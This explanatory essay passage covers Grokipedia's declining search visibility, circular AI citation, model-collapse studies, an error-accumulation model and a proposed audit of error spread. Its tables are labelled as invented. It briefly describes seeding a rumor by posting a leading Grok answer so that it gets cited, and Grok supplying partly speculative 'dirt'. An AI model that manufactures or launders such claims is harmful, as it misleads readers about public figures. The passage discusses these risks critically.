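Grokipedia's prominence in search results didn't last. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported on 10 February that the site was dropping quickly in Google's rankings after a peak in January. Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, which tracks how often chatbots mention companies, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews began recommending it less at about the same time. Stan Ventures' *The Rise and Fall of Grokipedia*, which uses Ahrefs data, reports that estimated monthly visits from search had fallen from 1.16 million to under 210,000 by April. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) describes further losses that spring, and a 3 August update says they were continuing. Search traffic fell sharply again between August and September.

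Peec AI explains the simultaneous drop by the fact that chatbots find pages through search engines, so a site that Google demotes also disappears from their answers. This is true of Google's own products, and Peec AI says there is evidence that ChatGPT relies heavily on Google too. If so, Google's ranking decisions did more to limit the spread of Grokipedia's errors than any correction to its articles.

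However, ChatGPT's citations can also change independently of Google. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. In August 2026, the share of ChatGPT's citations that went to the discussion site Reddit fell by 86% to about half a percent, and Lawfare notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows for sure why. A count of citations can therefore become outdated within a week.

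The public relations site Everything-PR repeated the March figures in October, and nobody seems to have published a newer count for Grokipedia across several chatbots. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), which Ahrefs last updated on 3 November, ranks Reddit, Wikipedia, Amazon, Forbes and Business Insider as the top five. Either Reddit had recovered since August or the two counts use different prompts, and this uncertainty is another reason not to compare counts from different firms.

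If chatbots cited these works less often, they would pass on fewer errors, but each error they did pass on would be just as harmful. DiResta and Robertson warn that an encyclopedia whose articles have silently stopped changing can spread outdated information through chatbots' answers. In July, during the 2026 halt, a chatbot that relied on Grokipedia's SpaceX article could have told users that the company's June share sale was still to come.

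### A footnote that leads back to Grok

Chatbots cite Grokipedia, which has itself cited a chatbot. At launch, its article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, said that he governed in the aftermath of the 1999 dioxin scandal, a food contamination affair that had damaged public trust in Belgian institutions. Triedman and Mantzarlis traced the footnote to a conversation on X in which a user had asked Grok, "Can you dig up some dirt on Guy Verhofstadt please?" Grok's answer included the claim about the scandal and ended by describing some of the dirt as solid and some as "speculative".

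The Grokipedia article's sentence about the scandal is probably true, but its footnote adds no evidence because it cites an earlier answer from the model family that wrote the article. If a chatbot then cites the article, its user sees a link to an encyclopedia. The user would have to open both the article and its footnote to discover that the source is an AI's answer to a request for damaging information.

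Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to such conversations, plus 232 citations of Grok's account on X. Only about one in 41,000 of Grokipedia's citations links to a conversation, so these links can't have affected many articles. The counts date from October 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated them, though a later study found some articles citing Grokipedia itself. A more serious concern is that anyone could create one of these sources. Somebody who wanted a rumor in a politician's biography could ask Grok a leading question, share the answer publicly and hope that Grok would later find it.

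Triedman and Mantzarlis call this "LLM auto-citogenesis". The cartoonist Randall Munroe invented the word "citogenesis" in 2011 for something human writers were already doing. In 2008, an American student named Dylan Breves jokingly wrote in Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and one of their articles later became Wikipedia's source for it. This took people about two years, but software that searches the web and writes thousands of articles a day could do the same much faster.

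### Why two sources may count as one

People trust a claim more when a second source agrees, and they are right to do so if the second source found out for itself. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. Suppose also that a source will state it nine times out of ten if it is true and one time in ten if it is false. The odds that the claim is true are then

- after one source states it: 9 to 1, or 90%
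- after two independent sources state it: 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or about 99%
- after a second source copies it from the first: still 9 to 1, or 90%

The copy adds no evidence because it would contain the same claim whether the claim was true or false. Partial copying adds almost none. If the second source copies the first 80% of the time and is checked independently otherwise, it will agree 98% of the time when the claim is true (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and 82% of the time when it is false (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). Agreement therefore raises the odds that the claim is true only from 9 to about 10.8, or the probability from 90% to 91.5%.

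An auditor who checks Grokipedia's claims against the web can accept only pages older than the article, so that copies of it don't count as confirmation. That would also exclude good new sources, and it wouldn't catch errors that Grokipedia inherited from older websites.

Wikipedia's editors have deprecated Grokipedia as a source, citing problems with verifiability, circular sourcing and copyright. Deprecation strongly discourages editors from citing a site but doesn't block it outright, and they can still cite the site for what it says about itself. The decision is sensible even for accurate articles, because many of them came from Wikipedia. Citing them would make Wikipedia its own source, which its rules already forbid.

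A Wikipedia editor who avoids citing Grokipedia can still repeat its errors. If a newspaper takes a false date from a chatbot that found it in Grokipedia, the editor may cite the newspaper in good faith. Choosing the newspaper over Grokipedia is usually right, but in this case both contain the same mistake. According to Trinity College Dublin, its researcher Taha Yasseri warns that citing sources such as Grokipedia can reinforce errors and biases, especially when "fluency is easily mistaken for reliability".

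### Training models on what models wrote

Training can also become circular when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme form of this. They further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it generate new text. They then trained the next model on that text and repeated the process for several generations.

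The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among when predicting real text, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original articles. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different colored tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, quality fell only slightly.

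Rare subjects disappear first. If one passage in 1,000 mentions our botanist, and the next model learns from 1,000 passages drawn at random, the chance that none of them mentions her is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If that happens, later generations cannot recover information about her from the generated text. An encyclopedia's readers would notice the missing coverage before they noticed nonsense.

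Critics objected that nobody deletes the old web each time a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it. Their language models then stopped getting worse. They also worked out a simple case exactly, in which each model fits a line to noisy data. If the first model's error is E, the error after *n* generations is

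- replacing the data each time: *n* × E
- adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × E

After ten generations, these come to 10E and 1.55E. The second can never exceed 1.65E, however many generations follow.

In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues limited the computing needed by training each model on a fixed-size sample from the growing collection of data. Quality declined, but slowly. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob and colleagues, is more pessimistic, showing mathematically that even a very small fixed share of generated text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible because a model can stop improving without its quality collapsing.

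The kind of generated text also matters. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large datasets, models reached the same quality five to ten times faster when one-third of the text was web pages reworded by a model than when they trained on web pages alone. Training only on textbook-style text composed by a model gave worse results. Grokipedia's versions of Wikipedia articles are closer to the reworded pages, while LLMpedia's articles, which a model wrote from memory, are closer to the composed textbooks. By this measure, Grokipedia might be useful training material.

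### What the experiments leave out about one encyclopedia

None of these experiments tested whether a model learns false claims from a particular encyclopedia. They mostly measured how well a model predicts text on average, and a wrong year of death has almost no effect on that average. A model could therefore show no sign of collapse and still repeat the claim that Bill Adair managed the Chicago White Sox.

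One encyclopedia is also a small part of a modern training set. Ahrefs found an average of 3,942 words in a sample of Grokipedia articles. If all six million articles were that long, they would contain about 24 billion words, or about 30 billion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so Grokipedia would make up about 0.2% of a training set that size.

Developers can give a source more weight in training than its size suggests. In 2020, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia's text an average of 3.4 times, but on less than half of its largest collection of web pages. A model would be more likely to learn Grokipedia's errors if its developer treated Grokipedia as a reference work like Wikipedia, but would have almost no chance of learning them from the site if the developer's filters removed it as low-quality AI text.

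The rest of the web may matter more than Grokipedia. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 random web pages from July 2026. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share could be somewhat different. But human text evidently still makes up most of the web, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no collapse under that condition.

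### How errors could build up

Collapse is about general quality, so a different calculation is needed for false claims. Imagine AI systems that write successive editions of an encyclopedia, each partly from earlier AI text. Let

- e = new errors, as a share of all claims in an edition
- s = the share of claims taken from earlier AI text
- r = the fraction of old errors in that text that survive checks

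If the error rate in the earlier text is x, the next edition's error rate is

e + s × r × x

The rate stops changing when it equals the one before, so x = e + srx, which gives

x = e / (1 − sr)

The two cases below use invented values, and new errors are 2% of claims in both. In the mild case, each edition takes 20% of its claims from earlier AI text and checks catch half of the old errors, so sr is 0.1. In the severe case, each edition takes 90% of its claims from earlier AI text and checks catch 10% of the old errors, so sr is 0.81.

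| Edition | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Second | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Third | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| Fifth | 2.2% | 6.9% |
| Tenth | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| Eventually | 2.2% | 10.5% |

The error rate levels off in both cases because each edition takes some claims from elsewhere and catches some old errors. In the severe case, though, it levels off at more than five times the rate of new errors. An auditor who measured only new errors would find a rate of 2% and miss the errors carried over from earlier editions.

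By the same formula, a better model that made half as many new errors would halve the eventual error rate in the severe case, to 5.3%. Checks that let through half as many inherited errors would cut it further, to 3.4%. In the mild case, the better model would help more than the checks, because there are few inherited errors to catch.

If writers drew on the web at random, s would be about 0.1, going by Pew's figure, and the error rate would settle only 11% above e even with no checks. The severe case is more plausible on subjects where Grokipedia or similar sites supply most of the pages, so an average for the whole encyclopedia could hide it. The model also assumes that e stays the same, but newer AI models may well make fewer errors. It treats all errors alike, although checks are probably better at catching an absurd claim than a year that is off by one.

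### A test that traces errors

An auditor could look for this kind of spread directly by tracking where an encyclopedia's mistakes reappear. Reference publishers have long done something similar to catch plagiarists. The 1975 *New Columbia Encyclopedia* included an invented photographer, Lillian Virginia Mountweazel, so that an entry on her in a rival work would be evidence of copying. An auditor shouldn't plant falsehoods in a public encyclopedia, but Grokipedia already has suitable errors, such as its merged biography of the two Bill Adairs.

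The auditor would collect errors found only in Grokipedia, save dated copies of the articles, and search the web and its archives to exclude errors with an earlier source. Each error should be specific enough that a model is unlikely to produce it by chance. Asking a model "Where did she die?" is better than asking "Did she die in Leeds?", because the second question might lead the model to repeat the error.

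To test whether an error comes from retrieval, the auditor would ask the same chatbot each question with web search on and off. If the error appears only with search on, and the answer cites Grokipedia, retrieval is almost certainly the cause. To test whether the error comes from training, the auditor would keep search off and compare models whose training data end before October 2025 with models that have later data.

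The older models are an important control because a model can make the same mistake without having seen Grokipedia. Two men with the same name are easy to confuse. The auditor should also prepare control errors that are equally plausible but that nobody has published, in case newer models simply guess more often. Here are invented results for 1,000 errors of each kind, as the share of questions on which the model gives the false answer:

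| | Older models | Newer models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found only in Grokipedia | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 points |
| Unpublished control errors | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |

Grokipedia's estimated effect is 3.5 percentage points (4.0 − 0.5), with a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points if the answers are independent. With only 200 errors of each kind, the margin would be about 4.5 points, so the same result could be due to chance. Finding 1,000 errors that occur nowhere else would take a lot of reading, so the auditor might start with claims that earlier audits have confirmed to be false.

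Grok needs separate treatment because it wrote Grokipedia. A later Grok model may repeat an error because both versions learned it from the same training data, rather than from Grokipedia. Models from other companies are a better test of whether Grokipedia spreads errors, though they also share many sources with Grok. A model may also learn a Grokipedia error indirectly, from another site that copied it. Blocking Grokipedia from the training data wouldn't prevent that.

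If a developer publishes its training data, the auditor can search it for the false sentence. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models and offers a tool, OLMoTrace, that matches a model's output to passages in the training text. For other models, the question-and-answer test is probably the best available, and nobody seems to have published one for Grokipedia.

The same questions could measure how quickly corrections spread. After Grokipedia fixes an error, the auditor would repeat the question every week with search on, and with search off whenever a new model comes out. If a chatbot with search on still gives the old answer after a month, it may be using an outdated copy of the page, another site that copied the error, or what it learned in training.
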